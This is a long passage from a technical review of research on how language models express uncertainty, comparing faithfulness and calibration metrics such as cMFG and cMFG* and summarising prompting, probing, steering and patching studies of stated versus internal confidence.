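Two 2026 papers with overlapping authors, one by Gani and colleagues and the other titled *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, replace cMFG with a revised score, cMFG*, because of empty bins. Some models' sample agreement never falls below a certain level, such as 0.6, which leaves six of the ten bins empty. If a program gives empty bins a default score of 0.5, a perfectly faithful model scores (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.70. In the 100-answer example, only two bins contain answers, so perfectly faithful hedges would score 0.60 and the blanket 0.7 would score 0.56.

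To calculate cMFG*, a program sorts the answers by internal confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. It then weights each group's mean faithfulness Fⱼ by the width wⱼ of the stretch of the confidence scale that the group covers:

cMFG* = Σ (wⱼ × Fⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

No group is empty, and the average covers only the range of confidence that the model has. Perfectly faithful hedges in the 100-answer example now score 1, as they should. The choice of formula can change which of two models ranks higher. In the metacognitive feedback paper, Gemini 3 Flash was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on cMFG but behind it on cMFG*.

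But cMFG* does not solve the problem of the blanket hedge. If a model's confidence covers a range of width w, a constant hedge at the midpoint is on average w / 4 away from it, and the score is:

cMFG* of the best blanket hedge = 1 − w / 4

A constant hedge can still score 0.75 over the full confidence scale. For confidence between 0.6 and 1, a constant hedge of 0.8 scores 0.90, and even a model that asserts everything scores 0.80. The metacognitive feedback paper's appendix on cMFG* nevertheless describes a faithfulness of 0.5 as the baseline for random or constant confidence. When confidence spans a narrow range, a model can score far above 0.5 even if its hedges carry no information about individual answers. A cMFG* score is easier to judge beside the score of the best constant hedge on the same answers, which can be calculated without extra sampling.

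### When calibration and faithfulness conflict

In the 100-answer example, calibration and faithfulness favor the same hedges because the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose instead that only 30 of the 50 firmer answers were right. A faithful editor would still write "90% sure", and a calibrated one would write "60% sure". Nobody could satisfy both. If c is internal confidence, a is accuracy and s is stated confidence, then:

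|s − c| + |s − a| ≥ |c − a|

The two gaps add up to at least the error in the model's own confidence, which is 0.3 here. If an editor wrote "75% sure", each gap would be 0.15.

Faithfulness and calibration conflict most when the model repeats a falsehood in every sample, such as a wrong date for the famous treaty. The faithful wording is then "certainly" or a plain assertion. A calibrated editor that has only the sample counts can't distinguish this answer from other unanimous ones. If 80% of unanimous answers are right, it would write "80% sure" on all of them, including the false one. To express more doubt about the false date alone, it would need other evidence, perhaps from a second model.

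Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness to calibration for two reasons. First, calibration requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, and models do this badly in the cases where hedges matter most. A model that can't do this at all can be calibrated only by hedging everything equally, which makes the hedges useless. Faithfulness depends instead on the model's internal confidence, which is in principle always available. Second, a calibrated hedge can misrepresent that confidence. They imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is sure of them. If it said "I think A, but I'm really not sure", it would sound less convinced than it is. Eikema and colleagues add that faithfulness has a practical advantage, because developers can train a model to hedge faithfully using only its own samples, without marking any answers as right or wrong.

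The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks because it counts only against judging hedges by the ECE alone. The Brier score already penalizes hedging every answer equally when correct answers can be partly distinguished from wrong ones. This is often possible to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues did it using semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.79.

The argument for calibration is that readers usually want to know whether the treaty date is right, not how often a chatbot would repeat it. Calibrated hedges can also use evidence from outside the model, such as its past error rate on similar questions. The metacognitive feedback paper treats the tension between calibration and faithfulness as unavoidable and makes the priority depend on the application, which seems right. Someone deciding whether to look up a date is better served by calibrated hedges with good resolution,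 while someone checking whether an edit has preserved the model's own confidence needs to measure faithfulness. An interface could also report both, for instance that the model gives this date every time but one in five such answers is wrong.

In these cases, Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean nearly the opposite of what Yona and colleagues mean. They call stated confidence faithful if a reader who adopts it would be little surprised by the truth. A flat assertion of the false treaty date is therefore very unfaithful by their definition, but scores a perfect 1 by Yona and colleagues'. Gani and colleagues point to another established use, in which faithfulness means that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

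## How far stated confidence departs from internal confidence

In most tests, an answer's wording is only weakly linked to the model's internal confidence even before editing, which limits how much an edit can weaken that link. Models tend to sound confident whether or not they would give the same answer if asked again, and instructions to hedge help only partly. But stated confidence does carry some information, and in a few tests it predicted which answers were right better than repeated sampling did.

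### Confidence scores out of ten

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed options, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual answers was 0.135, so the probability accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

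The correlation between ratings and probabilities rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues compared the mean rating and mean probability for each combination of model, task and prompt. Part of the rise came from instruction-tuned models having both higher ratings and higher probabilities than base models, which have had only pretraining. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and almost exactly zero among instruction-tuned models. Someone choosing a hedge for one treaty date needs to know about individual answers, where the relationship is weaker than in the averages across all models.

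| Average across tasks | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between rating and probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of the rating | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The instruction-tuned models' ratings were clearly worse calibrated. Their correlation with the probabilities was slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Zhang and colleagues could not tell which part of instruction tuning is responsible because they lacked details of how each model was trained.

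### Why bunched scores lose information

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to scores that bunch near the top of the scale. Smaller base models mostly rated their confidence at 8 or 10, whatever the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", in which many levels of internal confidence produce the same score. For example, if a model gives one treaty date a probability of 0.55 and another a probability of 0.95, but rates its confidence in both at 9, an editor that works only from the ratings cannot tell which date is less certain.

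In larger instruction-tuned models, the option probabilities also bunched near 1. A model that gives almost every answer a probability of 0.99 should state almost the same confidence every time, so the correlation between its stated and internal confidence will be low even if the model reports its confidence well. Some of the low correlations may therefore reflect a lack of variation in the internal measure.

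Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, more varied ratings correlated more strongly with the probabilities but also differed from them by more. A model that uses the whole scale may rank its answers better while still overstating its confidence in most of them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, which should not affect the ratings, raised them and weakened their correlation with the probabilities. An instruction to report the model's internal probabilities made no significant difference.

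Even so, the ratings were of some use. In a small test with GPT-4.1 Nano, Zhang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's rating raised accuracy to 78.3%. This suggests that better answers tended to come with higher ratings.

### Three ways of asking for the same confidence

Ghosh and colleagues found an even weaker relationship in five Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They used six sets of 500 questions, half on facts and half on mathematics. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.086 with the output of a probe, and was also nearly unrelated to agreement among ten sampled answers. When the researchers recalibrated the scores separately for each model and question set, the correlation with the probe rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this to differences in difficulty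 between the sets, so the higher correlation is weak evidence about individual answers.

They also checked whether the models gave consistent reports, by asking for confidence in three ways:

- as a whole number from 0 to 100
- as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- as a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

If numbers, labels and passing all measured the same thing, they should rank the answers similarly. Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum correlation of 0.60. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

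Under the scoring rule, a model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points from answering, so it should answer. Passing makes sense only when confidence is below two thirds. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 in 87% of their numerical replies, yet passed on more than a quarter of those same questions. A program that asked one of these models about its confidence and turned the reply into a hedge would therefore choose different hedges depending on how it asked. Sample agreement, which had twice the resolution of the verbal labels, avoids this problem because it does not depend on a self-report.

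Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict, before the model began to answer, whether its ten sampled answers would vary more than usual. On factual questions, the probes usually worked from the first or second layer of the network, while on mathematics they needed on average over a quarter of the layers. The early success on facts may not show that the model knows almost immediately whether it can recall something, because a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the early probe in nine of the eleven factual comparisons. Probes on later layers beat the classifier in all eleven, although choosing the best of 21 depths for each comparison inflates their scores.

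Some of a model's uncertainty is therefore predictable from the question alone, since questions about obscure people tend to produce inconsistent answers. An outside editor could use this to place hedges better than chance, without access to the model while editing. A developer would still need samples from the model to build the editor, because Ghosh and colleagues trained their word classifier on such samples. Like semantic entropy, the editor would also not distinguish between different answers to the same question.

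### What prompting gains

Users see confidence expressed in words more often than in numbers. Yona and colleagues provided the first widely used measurements in 2024, testing three Gemini models (Nano, Pro and Ultra), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used real search queries and questions from PopQA, a dataset about people and things that are often obscure. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on cMFG. The models often had reason to hedge, since even the most confident one had an average sample agreement of only about 0.8 on PopQA.

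Instructing the models to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.70, the best result in the study, but only from 0.54 to 0.59 on the search queries. When Yona and colleagues added worked examples, Ultra's PopQA score fell back to 0.53, while GPT-4's rose to 0.63. Adding "possibly" to every answer can score 0.75, higher than any of these results, so the scores alone can't show that the new hedges were in the right places. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence suggests that many were not.

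In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models, including GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores across ten datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The exact wording of the instruction mattered little.

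Some of the lowest scores are hard to interpret, because a model that asserts everything can score below 0.5 if most of the bins that contain its answers are at the uncertain end. Comparisons between models may partly reflect which bins had answers in them.

Liu and colleagues then tried 12 elaborate strategies, such as worked examples, invented personas and promised rewards. These improved a model's average score by at most 0.08 over a simple instruction. In one strategy, which resembled editing after generation, the model answered and then revised its response. This raised the scores of GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.07 and 0.04, but the scores of the three open models stayed the same or fell. Prompts meant to improve calibration could also reduce faithfulness. A method called Fact-and-Reflection, in which the model lists relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence,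 lowered scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

Liu and colleagues' own method did better. A second language model writes an instruction that tells the first it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. This raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time. To find out what caused the gain, Liu and colleagues removed the claims about self-awareness and kept the hedging advice. The table shows cMFG on PopQA, with a range where two different models wrote the instructions.

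| Instruction | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request to express uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Hedging advice only | 0.66–0.67 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Hedging advice and claims about self-awareness | 0.72–0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 |

Most of the gain for GPT-4o Mini and Llama comes from the hedging advice. Adding "possibly" to every answer can also achieve the best score, 0.75. The models may have learned from the advice where to hedge, or they may just have hedged more often. Measuring how well the hedges separate firm answers from weak ones would help distinguish these explanations.

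### Whether a model's hedges are consistent on its own terms

A model could get a low cMFG score even if its hedges carried information about its internal confidence, because the score relies on how people interpret each hedge, and the model might use hedges differently. For example, if it always wrote "perhaps" when its sample agreement was about 0.9 and "probably" when it was about 0.6, people would misread it, but an editor could fix this by replacing each hedge with the word people use for that level.

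Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge a model used, they averaged the sample agreement of the sentences containing it and called the result the hedge's marker internal confidence. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with agreement of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the marker internal confidence of "probably" would be 0.8. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category. They then used seven metrics to measure how stable and distinct these averages were.

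| Metric | What it measures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| ID-MAE | Average error when a hedge's figure predicts the confidence behind new uses on the same dataset | 0.08–0.16 |
| CD-MAE | The same error on a different dataset | 0.12–0.29 |
| M-AvgCV | How much the figure for one hedge varies between datasets | 0.11–0.40 |
| D-AvgCV | How far apart the figures for different hedges are within a dataset | 0.08–0.29 |
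| MRC | Whether hedges keep the same order from one dataset to another | 0.32–0.90 |
| MAC | Whether a hedge's figure is higher on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07–0.70 |
| MCC | Whether a hedge's figure is higher on datasets where the model's cMFG is higher | −0.66–0.68 |

The two metrics with "CV" in their names use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, if the figures for "possibly", "probably" and no hedge are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, their coefficient of variation is 0.43, but if they are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it is only 0.10. Most of the models were closer to the second case. GPT-5 scored 0.16, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.08.

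A translator can do little with hedges that differ so little. Liu and Cohan argue that a lack of variation in the models' confidence was not the cause, because agreement on each task generally ranged from 0 to 1. But most answers could still have had agreement near 1, so the range does not entirely rule out that explanation.

Translating hedges into confidence levels would also require a different mapping for each subject. The confidence value assigned to a hedge on one dataset predicted the model's internal confidence less accurately for uses of that hedge on other datasets than for new uses on the same one. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For many models, the value varied with the dataset's difficulty, so the same hedge accompanied more confident answers on easy questions than on hard ones.

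The rank correlations (MRC) seem more encouraging, since 11 of the 13 models scored at least 0.68, but these scores depend largely on including sentences with no hedge. If a model uses three hedges and the lower two swap places between two datasets, the rank correlation is 0.5. Adding plain assertions that rank top in both datasets raises it to 0.8, although the hedges are no more consistent than before.

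Removing the unhedged sentences had the reverse effect on real models, lowering the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. The correlation for one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, stayed at about 0.78. For most models, then, whether a sentence is hedged is more informative than which hedge it uses. A filter that adds "probably" to every sentence would erase the distinction between hedged and unhedged sentences, but replacing "probably" with "possibly" might lose little information.

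Liu and Cohan's results also suggest that at least part of the improvement in cMFG from *MetaFaith*'s instructions may come from more hedging overall. When they gave models an instruction of that type, the models' wording came closer to their confidence on average, but different wordings became harder to tell apart by the confidence behind them. The spread between hedges shrank in all four models they tested, from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B.

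### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, often with phrases such as "wait" or "maybe I should check". Gani and colleagues examined whether this language follows internal confidence in seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They scored how decisive each step of the working was and compared the scores with three measures of confidence, based on hidden states, token probabilities and sampling. For the sampling measure, they restarted the model from just before a step, generated ten continuations and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

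The gap between stated and internal confidence depended heavily on how internal confidence was measured. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on sampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that token probabilities are more closely tied to the surface wording. If so, the higher correlation is partly between the wording and itself, and the lower one is better evidence of how confident the model is in each step.

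They also compared ordinary versions of two models with versions trained on two million examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table gives results for graduate-level science questions, with internal confidence taken from the hidden-state measure.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
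| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less certain, but their internal confidence did not fall. They had picked up a hesitant style, much as if a filter had added hedges to their reasoning. The comparison is limited because the scores cover the reasoning rather than the final answer, and a model that writes "wait, let me check that" while solving a problem may not doubt the answer it reaches.

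Reasoning training does not always have this effect. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output sounded more certain than the standard reasoning version of the same model but had lower token-based confidence. Its stated and token-based confidence therefore matched better, with a cMFG* of 0.79 on a set of expert-level questions, compared with 0.55 for the standard version. *MetaFaith*-style prompts made the reasoning models more accurate but left their average cMFG* almost unchanged.

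### When stated confidence beats sampling

Earlier work seems to point the other way. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, all trained with RLHF. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error. Most of the companies did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from how often the most common answer appeared in ten samples. The study therefore came close to comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples.

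The table shows results for trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Tian and colleagues calculated the Brier scores after a single adjustment that makes all of a method's confidence scores more or less extreme. In each pair, the first figure is for sampling and the second for a stated number.

| Model and dataset | ECE | Brier |
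|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.077 / 0.084 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.186 / 0.165 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 / 0.350 | 0.362 / 0.227 |
| Llama 2 70B, TriviaQA | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.156 / 0.186 |
| Llama 2 70B, SciQ | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.243 / 0.239 |
| Llama 2 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.405 / 0.386 | 0.396 / 0.266 |

On trivia, the stated numbers had a much lower ECE but a slightly worse Brier score, a pattern that Ghosh and colleagues later found in smaller models. But on the misconception questions, stated confidence scored better on both measures. Models are likely to repeat popular falsehoods in every sample, so stating a lower number can give a better score. The Brier scores may also reflect small differences in accuracy, since the two methods did not always select the same answer.

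These results are compatible with weak faithfulness, because stated confidence can be well calibrated without matching internal confidence. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy, while Yona and colleagues and Liu and Cohan compared hedges with agreement among sampled answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

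The choice of models and prompts explains some of the remaining difference. Zhang et al. and Ghosh et al. tested open models, many of them small, and Tian et al. also got less consistent results with their one open model. Tian et al.'s best prompts asked for several answers with a probability for each. When GPT-4 gave four guesses on the science questions, its ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056.

### Newer models

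GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models in these comparisons with internal confidence. Tests of other recent models mostly compare stated confidence with accuracy. One such test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and mostly stated confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%.

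A low Brier score can come from accuracy as well as from good judgment about individual answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% on every question would have given it a score of 0.143. It scored 0.04 better than that, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini, but was right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% on every question would have scored 0.208, so by this comparison the volunteer's confidence was much more informative than Gemini's. Some right and wrong answers were also easy to separate on this benchmark, because a quarter of the questions were about things a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

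Models with quite different accuracy can also state similar average confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several models to read values from images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but stated an average confidence of 89%. The test had only 34 underlying questions, each in three versions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

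Stated confidence also remains bunched in some reasoning models after training that rewards good calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although the share of problems solved at the first attempt was 39.1% lower.

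There is some evidence of improvement when models judge other texts. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared successive GPT, Claude and Gemini models on a test of whether claims are faithful to a source. The newer models' verdicts were more consistent with the confidence they stated. But the model writes both the verdict and the confidence score, so the two can agree even if the score doesn't match how often the model would repeat the verdict.

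## How a model forms the confidence it states

If a model's stated and internal confidence correlate only weakly, its ratings may have little to do with its internal state, or they may depend on a part of that state that token probabilities and repeated samples do not capture. Researchers can test this by changing the internal state directly. In several open models, doing so changes the model's stated confidence, and much of the information relevant to the rating appears just after the answer, before the model is asked for a rating.

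### Causal dependence

Stated confidence depends causally on an internal state if changing that state, with the question and answer held fixed, changes the stated confidence. If s(q, a, h) is the confidence stated for question q and answer a when the internal state is h, then for some pair of states:

s(q, a, h₁) ≠ s(q, a, h₂)

A correlation is not enough to show this. A model might give low ratings whenever a question mentions an obscure treaty, and its samples might also disagree about obscure treaties, without either affecting the other. Holding the question fixed rules out that explanation. A filter that adds "probably" to "The answer is A" fails the test because it adds the word regardless of h.

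A model's confidence rating can depend causally on its internal state without being faithful to it. If moving the state from one extreme to the other only raised the rating from 85 to 95, a reader could learn very little about the state from the rating.

### Tracing a rating through the network

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran such tests mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The model answered trivia questions. It then received each question again with its answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The network's state at any point depends only on the text so far, so its state at the line break can reflect the question and answer but not the request. If that state influences the rating, the model began to assess its answer before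 the request appeared. Otherwise, it may work out its confidence only at the end of the prompt.

The researchers first tried steering the model by adding a chosen direction to its hidden state. To get this direction, they averaged the states for the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, and took the difference between the two averages. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised the model's rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the end of the prompt, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. One token after the line break, it had no effect.

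The researchers next used patching, which means damaging a computation and then restoring one piece of it. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, so the model could not read what it was rating, and its ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none. Most of the lost confidence therefore depended on other parts of the network.

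Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model's state at the line break held an assessment of the answer or just a copy of it. They moved that state from one question to another. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-rated one. Swaps between answers with similar ratings changed the ratings much less. If the same holds for the treaties, moving the line-break state from the minor treaty to the famous one would leave the text "The answer is D" unchanged but lower the model's rating of it.

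Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens. Attention is how a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The table shows results for a short prompt that called for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Link blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| End of prompt reading the question and answer | About 10%, no more than in a control test |
| End of prompt reading the line break | Up to 21%, in layers 30–36 |
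| Line break reading the answer | About 20%, in layers 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the end of the prompt, but some information takes other routes. With the longer ten-step prompt, blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% still changed.

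The main pattern also appeared with ratings from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. It partly held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, but replacing the state at the line break with an average did not disrupt that model's ratings, probably because the written reasoning contained much of the same information.

### What the rating reports

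A model's confidence rating seems to draw on a separate evaluation of the finished answer, rather than simply reporting how probable the answer's words were. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, had no effect on the rating.

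A gap between stated confidence and token probability does not by itself show that a model is misreporting. Suppose a model is asked for the year of a treaty and gives one year a high probability because it often appears near the treaty's name. The model then states low confidence in that answer because the year does not fit the countries that signed. The low rating would misstate the token probability but accurately report the later evaluation.

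A follow-up by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compares the two processes to recalling a fact and recognising whether a suggested answer is right. When Gemma judged its own trivia answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers it would catch (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did (0.74), and a probe at the line break was more accurate still (0.89). The probe also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (0.61), while the model's visible signals did no better than chance. Stated confidence therefore conveys only part of the model's internal assessment.

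### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. GPT-4o, for example, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, estimated from adjusted token probabilities, was about 77%.

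To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma toward lower or higher confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence one. They attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. Their measure of the change in confidence included the probability of the abstention option itself, which makes this split less informative. Even without the split, the drop in abstention shows that the internal state affects what the model does as well as the number it reports.

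Stated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with confidence based on token probabilities. In all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone. Stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear what its extra information is about.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects whether it will stand by its answer. Eight models rated their confidence in their answers and later chose between showing each answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For the four models that did not reason at length, Kumaran then removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account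 for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

This weakens the idea that the separate evaluation is a better judgment of the answer. A low rating may accurately indicate that a model would readily withdraw its treaty date, yet add little evidence that the date is wrong. The result may not hold for models that reason at length. In those models, ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, although Kumaran cautions that the probability of a single answer token captures little of such a model's uncertainty.

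### What an editor can recover

The network computes the state at the line break from the text, so the state is not a record of how the model wrote its answer. This is why the researchers could recreate it by putting the answer back into a prompt. The same model can therefore recover its assessment of A in a new conversation if it receives the same preceding text. The model also has access to this assessment when it answers a follow-up question, although its reply may convey it poorly. An outside editor cannot recover the assessment from the text and still needs a confidence signal.

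A reasoning model may need its reasoning as well as its final answer to assess that answer. Magistral's prompt included the full text of both. If a service discards the reasoning and sends back only the answer, even the same model will be missing some of the text its assessment depended on.

A hedge can depend on a state that forms after the answer only if the hedge comes after the answer, as in "The answer is A, but I'm not sure". In "The answer is probably A", the model writes "probably" before A. The model could still represent its likely answer before writing it, but the line-break experiments do not show that such a representation controls hedges. Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of short answers that contained no hedging words.

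### Hedging as a direction in the network

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) instructed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to express uncertainty within their answers, and used another language model to score how doubtful each answer sounded. They compared the models' hidden states at the end of questions that led to doubtful answers with those at the end of questions that led to assertive ones. The difference gave a single direction for each layer. Adding this direction during generation made the answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

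Some of a model's hedging can therefore be predicted before the model starts to answer, and an internal state can control it. But that state was only moderately related to how much the answers varied in meaning. The correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy, a measure of that variation, averaged 0.28 to 0.34 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

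Refusals explain part of the mismatch. If a model says "I don't know" in every sample, its answers all have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero even though the expressed doubt is as high as possible. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.59 on TriviaQA, where it refused 5% of questions, but only 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43%. Semantic entropy is a poor measure of internal confidence when a model consistently refuses, and the low correlation on PopQA does not show that the refusals were misplaced.

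Ji and colleagues also tried to close the gap. When a detector flagged an answer as probably wrong, they steered the model towards doubt, and did so more strongly if its semantic entropy was high and its wording assertive. The average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.55 in the smaller Llama and from 0.60 to 0.76 in the larger one. In the smaller model, confident wrong answers fell from 32% of responses to 22%, while refusals rose from 19% to 28% and correct answers fell by two percentage points. Steering in random directions also reduced confident errors, but by less, so some of the benefit came from disturbing the model rather than from the direction chosen.

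### Where information is lost

A model's stated confidence may not reflect the useful information its network contains about its answers. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but in the Qwen model for which they report the detailed comparison, the probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way and 0 that they were perpendicular. Removing the information used by one probe left most of the other's predictive power intact.

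Miao and Ungar conclude that the models' internal states contain information about how likely they are to be right, but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. This conclusion and the Gemma results can both hold because the two studies examined different moments. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence without letting the model answer and read its internal state at the end of the prompt, so there was no finished answer to assess. They also looked for a link between that state and accuracy, whereas the Gemma experiments tested what causes the confidence rating, whether or not it is accurate.

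When a model was asked to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy fell to −0.63 at one layer. When the model only gave a rating, the similarity reached a high of +0.26. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful because the prompt asked for the rating first and they took the model's states from before it began its reply. The instruction to solve the problem may have been enough to change those states.

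To fix this, the researchers used the accuracy probe to set how far to steer the rating for each question. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Steering thus added information that the rating had lacked. But the probe was trained on graded answers, so the improvement reflects what can be learned from the network's state, and not only an assessment that the model was already using.

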